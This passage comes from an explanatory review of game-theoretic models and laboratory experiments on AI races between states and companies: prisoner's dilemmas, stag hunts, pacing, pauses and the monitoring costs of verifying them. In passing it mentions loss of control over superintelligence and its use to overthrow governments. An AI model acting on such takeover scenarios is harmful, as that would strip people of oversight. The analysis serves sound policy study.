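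The paper's main example of growing decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 scientists had a much better idea of the amount. The American government spent heavily on the project, which cost 0.4% of GDP by 1944, and went ahead with the first test although Edward Teller had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had also entered the war in the meantime, which would by itself explain much of the change.

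The paper's other examples illustrate the model but don't test it, because they are easy to fit to it after the fact. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the missile race of the late 1950s to secrecy, because American officials wrongly believed the United States was far behind. They attribute the space race to openness, because everyone could see Sputnik. Yet both races involved the same two rivals, and both intensified around October 1957.

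### The price at which caution becomes stable

Governments rarely choose a precise numerical level of safety. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between developing AI at a baseline pace and accelerating by taking resources away from reducing risk.

One of the countries is certain to build general AI. It receives *A*, and the other, which adopts the technology later, receives *B*. If both accelerate or both are cautious, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*, below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the dangers of misuse, war and loss of control.

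Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and *x* is 0.3. Two cautious countries each expect 60, halfway between 100 and 20. A country that accelerates alone expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76, minus *c*. Its cautious rival expects 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44, also minus *c*. If both accelerate, their chances are even again and each expects 60 minus *c*.

With *c* at 10, the payoffs are as follows, the first country's before the second's:

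| | Second is cautious | Second accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **First is cautious** | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| **First accelerates** | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma: both countries accelerate and get 50, when they could have had 60. Raising *c* to 25 changes the game:

| | Second is cautious | Second accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **First is cautious** | 60, 60 | 19, 51 |
| **First accelerates** | 51, 19 | 35, 35 |

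A country facing a cautious rival now loses 9 by accelerating, so mutual caution is stable. Mutual acceleration is stable too, because a country that stayed cautious against an accelerating rival would get 19 instead of 35. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and it has the payoffs of a stag hunt.

The change comes at *c* = 16, the amount acceleration adds to a country's expected prize when its rival is cautious (76 − 60). In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is less than (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) and a coordination game if it is greater. Governments could therefore make restraint stable without making AI more dangerous, by narrowing the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes. If they agreed to share the benefits so that B rose from 20 to 60, the threshold would fall from 16 to 8, and restraint would be stable at a *c* of 10.

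Even when mutual caution is stable, each country has to trust the other to be cautious. With these numbers, a country should be cautious only if it thinks its rival has at least a 16/*c* chance of being cautious. The required chance falls as both sides fear acceleration more, from 64% when *c* is 25 to 32% when it is 50 and 10% when it is 160.

This depends on both governments fearing disaster equally. Suppose American leaders put *c* at 25 and Chinese leaders put it at 10. China then accelerates whatever the United States does. If the United States knows this, it accelerates too, because 35 is better than 19. The less worried government therefore determines the outcome for both. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a milder version of this in their model, where a state that minds disasters a lot takes fewer precautions when its rival minds them less.

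Abraham and colleagues also assume that one accelerating country causes as much danger as two, and they acknowledge that changing this assumption would change the game. If *c* were 10 when one country accelerated and 30 when both did, a country facing an accelerating rival would get 34 by staying cautious and only 30 by accelerating too, which would make the game chicken.

### The dispute over which game is real

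*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against a race to superintelligence using its advocates' own assumptions. These advocates believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. A machine that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it, if that country lost control. Rivals would have reason to attack that country's data centres and chip factories before the machine was finished. The few people in charge of it could also overthrow their own government. If all this is true, each state would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would build it only for fear that another state would.

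Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. According to their text, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. Their table, read in the usual way with the row player first, swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back best whatever the rival does. With the payoffs in the text, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will.

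Cooperation requires much more trust in another of the paper's examples. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. If it stops, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. Building therefore carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and stopping carries a 20% chance, so it builds. It would stop only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not go ahead. The paper favours cooperation, and the trust required in its two examples differs by a factor of eight.

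Part of the dispute is about what restraint means. In the RAND game, somebody builds general AI even if both countries are cautious, so a cautious country always risks coming second. For Katzke and Futerman, restraint means that nobody builds general AI, so a state has to compare racing alone with the status quo.

Suppose that, compared with the present situation, winning is worth 1 more and catastrophe 9 less. If racing has a probability *p* of ending in catastrophe, a state that races alone can expect to gain (1 − *p*) − 9*p*, or 1 − 10*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 10%. Above that, mutual restraint is stable however bad losing the race would be, because a state cannot lose to a rival that is holding back.

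The fear of losing instead affects how much states must trust each other before they hold back. If *p* is 20%, two evenly matched states that each rate the harm of losing at 1 need to be 44% sure of the other's restraint. If they rate it at 5, they need to be 71% sure. Someone who describes in detail what China would do with superintelligence is therefore giving a reason to demand strict verification. To show that no agreement could be stable, they would have to argue that catastrophe is unlikely, or that its harm wouldn't greatly exceed the benefit of winning.

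In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) study how the answer changes when one state is ahead. Each state either pauses or races. They assume that pausing is perfectly safe and that racing brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if the state wins. They measure the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely.

When the winner takes everything and small leads count for a lot, the formulas give three ranges for equal rivals. If catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt. Above 8.9 times, each pauses regardless of what the other does.

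If one state has a lead that would let it win 88% of the time when both choose the same policy, it gains little from racing and would endanger a victory it can already expect, so it is willing to pause if the other state does. Once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds 1.4, it pauses even if the other state races. The laggard would win only 12% of the time if both paused but 38% of the time if it raced alone, so it joins the moratorium only if the harm is above 3.6. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

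A clear leader is thus easier to persuade to pause than a laggard, and near-equals are under the most pressure to race. As long as American companies are well ahead, the American government should be more willing than the Chinese government to accept a moratorium. If China is right behind, as some American officials say, a pause is hardest to justify.

These thresholds depend heavily on the inputs. The 15% risk is an estimate based on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. If racing carried a 5% risk, equal rivals would need to think catastrophe 2.9 times as bad as winning is good, instead of 1.6 times, before a mutual pause became stable. Greater uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence lowers the threshold, because neither state can be confident that a sprint would succeed. A "pause" in this model is temporary, since one of the two states still ends up with superintelligence,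 built safely, so the formulas don't cover a permanent ban.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, and point to open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government safety institutes. These are good evidence of what researchers and voters fear, but weaker evidence of what governments would give up. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary for general readers from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, the group accepts that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still care more about the prize than about losing control.

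Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, argues that the fact that rivals are racing does not show that racing benefits them. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) imagines several cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates, each afraid that another will get its horse in first. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, and whether any city gains by being quick depends on which it is.

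States would rush in a prisoner's dilemma, but also in a stag hunt between rivals who don't trust each other, or if their leaders had misjudged the risk. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know how large the danger is, how leaders perceive it, and whether either side would slow down if it were sure the other had.

### Companies that race at a loss

A race can be bad for everyone involved even if no one is making a mistake by racing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and disaster becomes more likely once general AI arrives. Firms expect to gain from reaching general AI until the market passes a critical size. Beyond that size they expect to lose but race anyway, which can be rational because a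 firm that stopped would still be exposed to whatever its rivals built.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons why companies develop AI too fast. One is the commercial prize for arriving early. The other is that a catastrophe at any company would ruin them all, but each considers only its own loss. Each company in the model chooses once what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable.

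In the main example, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A rule that held them all to the share that is best for them jointly would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 6%. The companies would have to stop nearly all capability research at first, but growing computing power would still get them to AI that surpasses human scientists.

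Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, and set the strength of the commercial contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research, so the results are not forecasts. Averaged over two ways of calculating it, the contest's share of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule is 44% if the starting chance of catastrophe is 25%, and 65% if it is 75%.

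The model is more useful for comparing policies. If one company adopts the cautious share alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less of the benefit. An agreement to audit safety without limiting speed doesn't slow the race at all, because each company still gains as much from going faster.

Companies would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group if each published its discoveries immediately, since none could then get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues warn about a different kind of openness, in which telling a rival that you are slightly ahead gives it a reason to hurry. In practice, companies publish late and selectively, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

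### What carries over to earlier harm

Almost all of these models concern a single disaster at the end of the race. Katzke and Futerman write only about superintelligence, as do Roussel and colleagues. In the single-play RAND game, the countries incur *c* only when general AI arrives. Gan counts only the danger during the final stretch. None of their risk figures therefore measures the chance of a crashed power grid or an accidental war while AI is still limited.

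Emery-Xu and colleagues come closer, because the technology in their model could be any dangerous weapon, including a biological one. In one version of the model, the risk depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's. This version suits the period before general AI, when many states and companies are using risky systems at the same time. In it, each state receives less of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes fewer precautions and total risk rises.

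*Safety Not Guaranteed* also covers risks that could arise early, such as a crisis that escalates by accident. In its model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study early release in *AI Safety and Competition*. An advantage to being first can lead companies to deploy too soon, especially if their systems are similar enough to share the same faults. But a company may also wait and learn from the problems its competitor finds, so competition can make deployment too slow as well as too fast. Some careless deployment would happen even without a race. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that using AI agents whose work nobody has time to check becomes profitable because much of the risk falls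 on other people.

The assumption that one side wins also fits this period badly. A Lawfare critique of the race metaphor points out that military AI has no finish line and that rivals quickly copy each other's advances. In the RAND game, easy copying raises B towards A, which makes caution easier to sustain.

The difficulty of restraint depends on how the harm compares with what a country gains by getting ahead, so the limited size of early harm doesn't by itself make restraint harder. Dividing every payoff in the RAND game by ten, so that A is 10, B is 2 and *c* is 2.5, lowers the threshold from 16 to 1.6, but the game is still a stag hunt.

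Here the situation before general AI looks worse than it does at the end. Suppose leaders believe that a lead today will decide who gets general AI and who dominates the world afterwards. They will then value the lead at about the full 100, and the harm from accidents they risk in the meantime at perhaps 2 or 3. Those payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma, even if the same leaders would face a stag hunt over superintelligence itself. Katzke and Futerman reach a similar view for a different reason. They think states could verify a ban on superintelligence, but they expect arms control for AI in general to fail because its military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart.

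But in a race that lasts for years, each side can repeatedly see what the other has done and respond. A game played once leaves out this reason for restraint.

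## What games played over time predict about restraint

Repetition changes the prisoner's dilemma because a state can respond to a broken promise in later rounds. Suppose the two states in the $100 billion contest play repeatedly, and each holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Breaking the truce gains a state $50 billion once and costs it $50 billion in every later round. The state therefore loses overall if it expects more than one further round, which is true when the chance of another round after each one is above one half.

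Restraint also depends on patience, for the same reason. A government that cares little about anything after the next election gives little weight to the later losses, so it behaves as if the game were nearly over. A known last round makes restraint even harder. If both states know that the tenth round is the last, nobody can punish a defection in it, so both race. They then have no truce to protect in the ninth round, so they race in that one too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. It doesn't apply if nobody knows which round is the last.

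Repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each state expects the other to race in every round, racing in every round is also an equilibrium.

### A prize that ends the game

General AI fits this picture badly because it arrives only once. Abraham and colleagues therefore extend their two-country model to a game that repeats until somebody builds general AI. In each round, both countries choose caution or acceleration. With probability *p*, general AI doesn't arrive, and they collect an interim payoff and play again. Otherwise it arrives, and the game ends with the single-play payoffs: A for being first or B for being second, minus *c* if either country accelerated.

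The interim payoffs are C each if both are cautious and D each if both accelerate. A country that accelerates alone gets F. On average, the countries collect these payoffs *p*/(1 − *p*) times before the end, which is nine times if *p* is 0.9 and a quarter of a time if *p* is 0.2. Permanent caution is therefore worth

(A + B)/2 + C*p*/(1 − *p*)

to each country, and a permanent race is worth

(A + B)/2 − *c* + D*p*/(1 − *p*).

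A country that breaks the truce gets the value of a permanent race plus the gain from one round of surprise. If general AI arrives in that round, the defector has better odds of being first, and if it doesn't, the defector collects F instead of D. Under a grim trigger, caution lasts if the cost of the punishment exceeds the gain from the surprise:

*c* + (C − D)*p*/(1 − *p*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) + *p*(F − D),

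where *x* is a cautious country's chance of being first against an accelerating rival.

Take the single-play numbers that led both countries to accelerate (A = 100, B = 20, *x* = 0.3 and *c* = 10). With C at 5, D at 2 and F at 8, the repeated game gives these values:

| | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staying cautious** | 105 | 63.3 | 61.25 |
| **Breaking the truce** | 75 | 63.3 | 64.5 |

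Two countries that would race in a single game can stay cautious over repeated rounds when general AI has only a 10% chance of arriving in each round. Once the chance passes 60%, they no longer stay cautious. Their restraint depends entirely on the threat of punishment. If the rival never responded, a country that accelerated in every round at *p* = 0.9 would get 138, compared with 105 from caution.

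A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice that a rival has accelerated and to respond. A 60% chance that general AI arrives within a year is about a 20% chance within a quarter. At those odds, restraint is on the verge of failing among countries that need a year to respond, while countries that can respond within three months are still well within the range where restraint can hold. Restraint fails when general AI may well arrive before anyone can respond to cheating.

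Abraham and colleagues keep *p* fixed and leave a changing *p* to future work, though the change could matter a great deal. In this example, a country always gains by racing alone for one round if doing so has no effect on later rounds. If both countries knew the exact date on which *p* would fall from 0.9 to 0.2, they would expect to race from then on, and the truce would unravel back to the present, as it does in a game with a known last round. Uncertainty about the date of general AI therefore helps sustain a truce, even though it makes planning harder.

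When general AI is far away, restraint depends on whether two cautious countries do better in the meantime than two racing ones (C > D). If fast progress brought both countries enough growth and medicine to make D equal 7, breaking the truce at *p* = 0.9 would be worth 115.5, compared with 105 for caution. In that case, a longer wait for general AI would make restraint harder.

The interim payoffs in the RAND report are returns on investment from gradual progress. Abraham and colleagues don't use a low D to represent earlier accidents, cyberattacks and clashes, but their model can be applied that way. If such harm lowers each country's payoff by 4 in every round in which anyone accelerates, D falls to −2 and F to 4. At *p* = 0.9, breaking the truce is now worth 39 instead of 75. But the truce still fails once *p* drops below 0.3, compared with 0.4 before. Early harm makes restraint much more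 valuable while general AI is distant, but prolongs it only a little at the end.

### When a lead lasts

Repetition has the opposite effect in another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). Root starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, "wonder weapons" that come with breakthroughs, and the possibility of preemptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry less stable.

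How much repetition encourages restraint depends on how much of its lead a country keeps after being punished for breaking the truce. In the game of Abraham and colleagues, the odds return to even as soon as the rival accelerates too. But a country that gets ahead may well stay ahead. Suppose that racing alone for one round gives it a 70% chance of being first for the rest of the game. At *p* = 0.9, breaking the truce is then worth 89.4 instead of 75. Caution is still better, but not once *p* falls below 0.78. A 22% chance of arrival in each round is therefore enough to end the truce, compared with 60% in the original game.

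*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites an older result about games played over time, in which rivals who understand each other perfectly still fight because an advantage won today also benefits the winner later. Sabotage is attractive for the same reason, since damaging a rival's data centre gives the attacker a lead until the rival rebuilds it. A state that expects an attack therefore has a reason to strike first.

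Root finds that cooperation can return when the model includes dangers that accumulate, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems to others. Similarly, in the repeated game, raising *c* from 10 to 17 makes caution stable at every value of *p*, even if a lead lasts. As in the single-play game, both governments have to believe in the danger. A government that doesn't can treat its rival's warnings as a trick to slow it down.

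### Keeping pace with safety

A country or company can develop AI at many different speeds and change speed at any time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this choice for two firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. They published the paper that September, when several heads of American AI companies were endorsing proposals to pace development.

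At every moment, each firm picks a speed between 0 and 1 at which to add capability. Its profits rise by α for each unit of capability it adds and fall by a smaller amount, β, for each unit its rival adds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits, and the danger may increase with that firm's distance from the threshold.

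Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed *g*, while racing adds 1 − *g* more capability per unit of time. To compare the two, Fudenberg and Koh calculate an effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster at which a race starting from the threshold would be worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual danger, which may rise.

If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is the only outcome, because the extra growth is worth the danger even when both firms race. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because even a firm whose rival never slows down would gain by pacing for a while. Between these values, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

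For example, let each firm's profits grow by 20% a year when it develops at full speed and shrink by 10% a year when its rival does. The possible outcomes are then as follows:

| Yearly hazard if safety moves at half of full speed | Yearly hazard if safety moves at four-fifths of full speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Below 2% | Only racing |
| 5% to 10% | 2% to 4% | Racing or pacing |
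| Above 10% | Above 4% | Only pacing |

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because it leaves less growth to give up. Patience also helps if danger rises with distance above the threshold, since a patient firm gives more weight to the greater danger later in the race. But if danger is zero at the threshold and rises steadily beyond it, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety progresses at almost full speed.

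In the middle range, both firms would rather that both pace, as both hunters would rather catch the stag, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh describe a case in which a firm with a small lead slows to the speed of safety while its rival keeps racing, then resumes the race once the rival has caught up. The firm earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. That is a small loss for finding out whether a rival will reciprocate, though a firm that was sure its rival wouldn't slow down would have no reason to accept it.

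The pacing equilibrium would be hard to accept in a contest between states, because the firm behind races until it draws level and the leader lets it. An American government would have to let China catch up and trust it to slow down afterwards. If capability is already far enough above the threshold, both firms race because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, though they might have accepted a pause earlier.

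Fudenberg and Koh's firms care only about their own profits, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they also counted the public's losses. But the disaster in their model puts both firms out of business for good, while an industry would survive most of the harms likely before general AI. A disaster that permanently halved profits each time it happened would deter racing only as much as a fatal one half as likely. In the example with safety at half speed, pacing would then be possible only if such disasters happened at a rate of at least 10% a year.

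### A head start in secret

If firms can observe each other's actions immediately, a firm that breaks a pacing arrangement gains nothing before its rival responds. In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, a grim trigger (the threat to race forever after any breach) can therefore sustain permanent pacing if both firms prefer it to a permanent race. This requires no further patience, but the hazard must stay low enough for racing to remain a credible punishment.

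But AI companies use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag during which a new model is invisible to the rival and brings in no profit. A firm that speeds up in secret builds a lead equal to the lag times 1 − *g*. Its rival can then race in response but can't take the lead away.

Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower limit, and holds at any lag if the hazard is above the upper limit. Between the limits, it holds only up to a maximum lag. With safety at half speed, the growth rates in the example and a discount rate of 15% a year, the formula gives a maximum lag of about one year for a constant hazard of 5.5% and 2.1 years for a hazard of 6%. If all the yearly rates were ten times as high, as they might be in a fast-moving industry, the 2.1 years would shrink to 11 weeks.

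A company can shorten the lag by letting outsiders follow its internal work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having evaluators work inside the company, such as staff of METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems. Opening up could benefit the company, since its rival would have less reason to race as a precaution.

Gan studies how a formal pause changes the time available to respond if a country secretly resumes work. In the worked example, the follower is six months behind the leader when both stop improving their models. If it secretly resumed work immediately, it would need 12 months to catch up, because it gets 81% of its initial progress by copying the leader and has less to copy as the gap closes. But both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. After two years, the follower could catch up in only 5.74 months, although the gap in capability has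 not changed.

A shorter response time makes a secret advance more tempting, so the countries have to spend more on monitoring to deter it. When the follower needs less than 6.89 months to catch up, the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. The pause reaches this point after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day. If the countries also verify that each is doing an agreed amount of safety research, the pause lasts 25.5 months.

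By these figures, a five-year pause like the one in *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project scenario that Gan sets out to test, would need much cheaper monitoring or much faster responses. Limiting the growth of computing power would also help, because that growth shortens the time available to respond. Like the figures in Gan's model of racing companies, the dates are not forecasts, and they depend on the same 75% chance of catastrophe. If the danger were smaller, both countries would gain less from a pause and would pay for less monitoring.

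Close rivals find such an agreement harder to keep. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A pause would therefore need more monitoring as China's access to chips improves, though China would also have less reason to fear that the pause was a way of keeping it behind.

### Dealing with a laggard

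Even without punishment, a state may hold back because it could learn to use a technology safely while it waits. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models this choice. Two states gain knowledge at random intervals. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The first to deploy successfully wins, but a disaster is worse for both states than losing.

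A lagging state is most dangerous when it badly wants to avoid losing and is capable enough to win by neglecting safety. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version of its AI that it understands better, so the overall risk can fall. A gap is safer than a tie when the lagging state would rather wait. This complicates the conclusion drawn from single-play models, in which close rivals often take the greatest risks.

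Making the technology safer can also raise the overall risk of disaster. In an example with fairly low hostility, both states deploy their most powerful versions at every opportunity if each attempt has less than a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard can hold back, and above 20% the leader can too, until the laggard catches up. A safety improvement that cut the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% would raise the overall risk, because both states would stop waiting. A much larger improvement would lower it, and so would a small one if the states were so hostile that they were already deploying everything they had.

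*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, also examines how a leader might persuade a laggard to drop out. In its model, two states do research that may eventually produce transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. Neither knows how many discoveries this will take. Along the way, research benefits each of them but sometimes causes accidents that hurt both, so the model covers harm before general AI as well as the final prize.

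In the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, which keeps the gap constant. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both go back to racing. Under the deal, the leader reaches transformative AI first, and the laggard gets tested technology without paying for the research. There are also fewer accidents because only one side is experimenting.

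Whether the deal holds depends on how many discoveries the laggard is behind. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard that is one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. When it is two behind, both sides keep the deal. When it is three or more behind, the leader stops sharing because it no longer fears the laggard. They call this a Goldilocks effect. Higher stakes can help the deal hold by making the leader more afraid of losing. When they reduce the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1 in this example, the leader won't share no matter how far behind the laggard is.

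Paying a laggard cash to stay out of the race can fail where sharing technology works. If the laggard does no research and receives only money, it falls further behind until it can no longer threaten to race, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will race while it still can, and a leader that expects this won't start paying. Sharing technology keeps the laggard able to return to the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

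Some of these deals can hold even when nobody can observe cheating. If transformative AI is many steps away, or accidents are very harmful, a laggard may not find secret research worth the expense and danger. A leader that can hide its discoveries might instead promise to share one at regular intervals, although a run of bad luck could leave it with nothing to share and make it appear to be cheating.

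The main precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that it should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to other states. Countries without the bomb objected to a treaty that gave them nothing in return, and the final text included commitments to share civilian nuclear technology with them. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

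It is uncertain how much of this the bargain achieved. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that security guarantees from allies also played a part, and that some studies have found countries more likely to seek nuclear weapons after receiving help with civilian nuclear technology. One of those studies also found that countries that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme.

The nonproliferation treaty is weakest as a precedent for the rivalry that matters most, between the United States and China. Most countries that gave up the bomb were not competing to dominate the world, and many had a nuclear-armed ally. Under a similar agreement on AI, China would have to accept that the United States would get transformative AI first, and China has no ally strong enough to protect it from the result. The treaty is a better model for what the two countries could jointly offer everyone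 else.

### Why openness helps in some models and hurts in others

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, rivals can face a greater risk of disaster when they know each other's capabilities. But Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms should reveal their internal progress, and the repeated RAND game depends on countries being able to detect acceleration. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the rivals in each model have different options for acting on what they learn.

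In a game played once, a team that discovers a rival close behind can protect its lead only by taking fewer precautions. In a game played over time, it can also offer to slow down if the rival does and threaten to speed up if the rival cheats, but both require it to see what the rival is doing.

The models also differ in what a lead is worth. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the smallest lead wins everything, so knowing the exact gap is very valuable, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, a small lead brings slightly higher profits. Stafford and Trager add that information does harm in Armstrong and colleagues' model because teams know exactly what they must do to win. Nobody knows that while the steps to transformative AI remain unclear, so they expect openness to do more good in the near term than it might at the end of the race.

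But openness can be dangerous in a long race too. *Safety Not Guaranteed* warns that if states can easily steal each other's secrets, a laggard that had given up may become capable enough to gamble. A state with a temporary lead would also have a reason to use it before others caught up. Both dangers arise because the information includes the technology itself, so a rival that learns how far ahead the leader is also learns how to catch up.

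Even information only about a rival's conduct can have perverse effects. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can each stop developing a technology but can't start again. If news of a stop travels slowly, a firm that stops can't count on its rival to follow in time, and both may race until a disaster occurs. If news travels fast enough, every race ends, but each firm would still prefer the other to stop first, so they wait and develop the technology further than either would like.

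In the next version of the model, each firm suspects that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. With little trust, both race to disaster, while two rational firms with a great deal of trust are very unlikely to race forever. At levels of trust in between, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both possible. Somewhat faster news of what the rival is doing can then make things worse, because a firm loses little by waiting to see the rival stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. Very fast news removes this problem. A modest increase in transparency between rivals who half trust each other might therefore be worse than none.

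This problem is less serious for AI because a firm that pauses can resume work. If it finds that its rival hasn't paused, it loses only the time it spent paused, whereas a firm that closes its research programme for good risks much more.

States can most safely reveal whether they are keeping to an agreed speed, without giving details that would help a rival copy their work. An inspector could report that a company had trained no model above a certain size without revealing the company's methods. States may still refuse, because inspections good enough to prove compliance can also expose weaknesses to an enemy. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this is one reason arms control is rare. The monitoring costs in Gan's model include only the resources used, so a government that also fears what inspectors might learn would abandon a pause sooner than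 month 18.9, or never agree to one.

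## Laboratory experiments on racing

Models of racing usually assume that each player works out its best choice and then makes it. Experimenters can test this by paying people to compete under known rules. The stakes are only a few dollars or pounds, but because experimenters know exactly what each player could gain or lose, they can measure how far behaviour departs from the equilibrium.

### Paying more than the prize is worth

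In the simplest race, like the one between two states for $100 billion, each player's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. In the first laboratory version, in 1989, pairs of people competed for $8. In equilibrium each would have spent $2, but on average they spent significantly more. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 such experiments and found significant overspending in 28. The median excess over equilibrium spending was 72%, and the excess in those 28 experiments ranged from 10% to 256%.

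Overspending grows with the number of players, so the median is probably too high for a race between two states. Sheremeta's regression predicts overspending of about 22% for two players who keep changing opponents and start with as much money as the prize is worth. In the contest between two states, winning is worth $200 billion more than losing, because the loser pays the winner $100 billion. Overspending by 22% would raise each state's spending from $50 billion to $61 billion, and their combined loss from $100 billion to $122 billion.

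Larger contests can cost more than the prize itself. In one experiment in the review, players overspent by 30% in groups of two, 61% in groups of four and 230% in groups of nine. Those rates imply the following totals, as shares of the prize:

| Players | Total spending in equilibrium | Actual total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 65% |
| 4 | 75% | 121% |
| 9 | 89% | 293% |

All three contests were negative-sum, because the players could have spent nothing and left the result to chance. With four or nine players, the average player would have done better by staying out. A player who dropped out of these contests could lose nothing more, unlike a firm that drops out in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

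In *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, Chowdhury and Marini (2024) describe another pattern in the same 30 experiments, in which overspending first rises and then falls as players start with more money relative to the prize.

How much of this applies to states depends on why people overspend. Some overspending is error. When Sheremeta gave groups of four people 60 units each to compete for a prize of 120, each person spent 29.3 on average, above the equilibrium of 22.5. With only 40 units each, they had less room for large mistakes and spent 21.0. People also spend less when they have earned the money first. A finance ministry may therefore make fewer such mistakes than a student spending money provided by the experimenter.

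Other motives probably affect governments at least as much. In one of Sheremeta's experiments, more than 40% of participants paid to compete for a prize worth nothing, apparently because they wanted to win. Many people also care about finishing ahead of their rivals, even if they end up with less themselves. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) reports even more overspending in contests between groups, which some researchers attribute to people's loyalty to their own side and hostility to the other.

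Fairly simple changes reduce the waste. When two contestants could talk, they usually agreed to spend almost nothing. In other experiments, people often let a coin toss decide the winner, even when the result wasn't binding. Contestants also spent closer to the equilibrium when they split the prize in proportion to their spending than when one player took it all.

### Choosing between safe and unsafe development

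People who overspend in a contest aren't necessarily willing to neglect safety. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested that willingness directly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online, paired them at random and asked each to play a company in a technological race.

In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each round also paid them in units worth two pence. The player's payoff comes first:

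| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays Safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **Player plays Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

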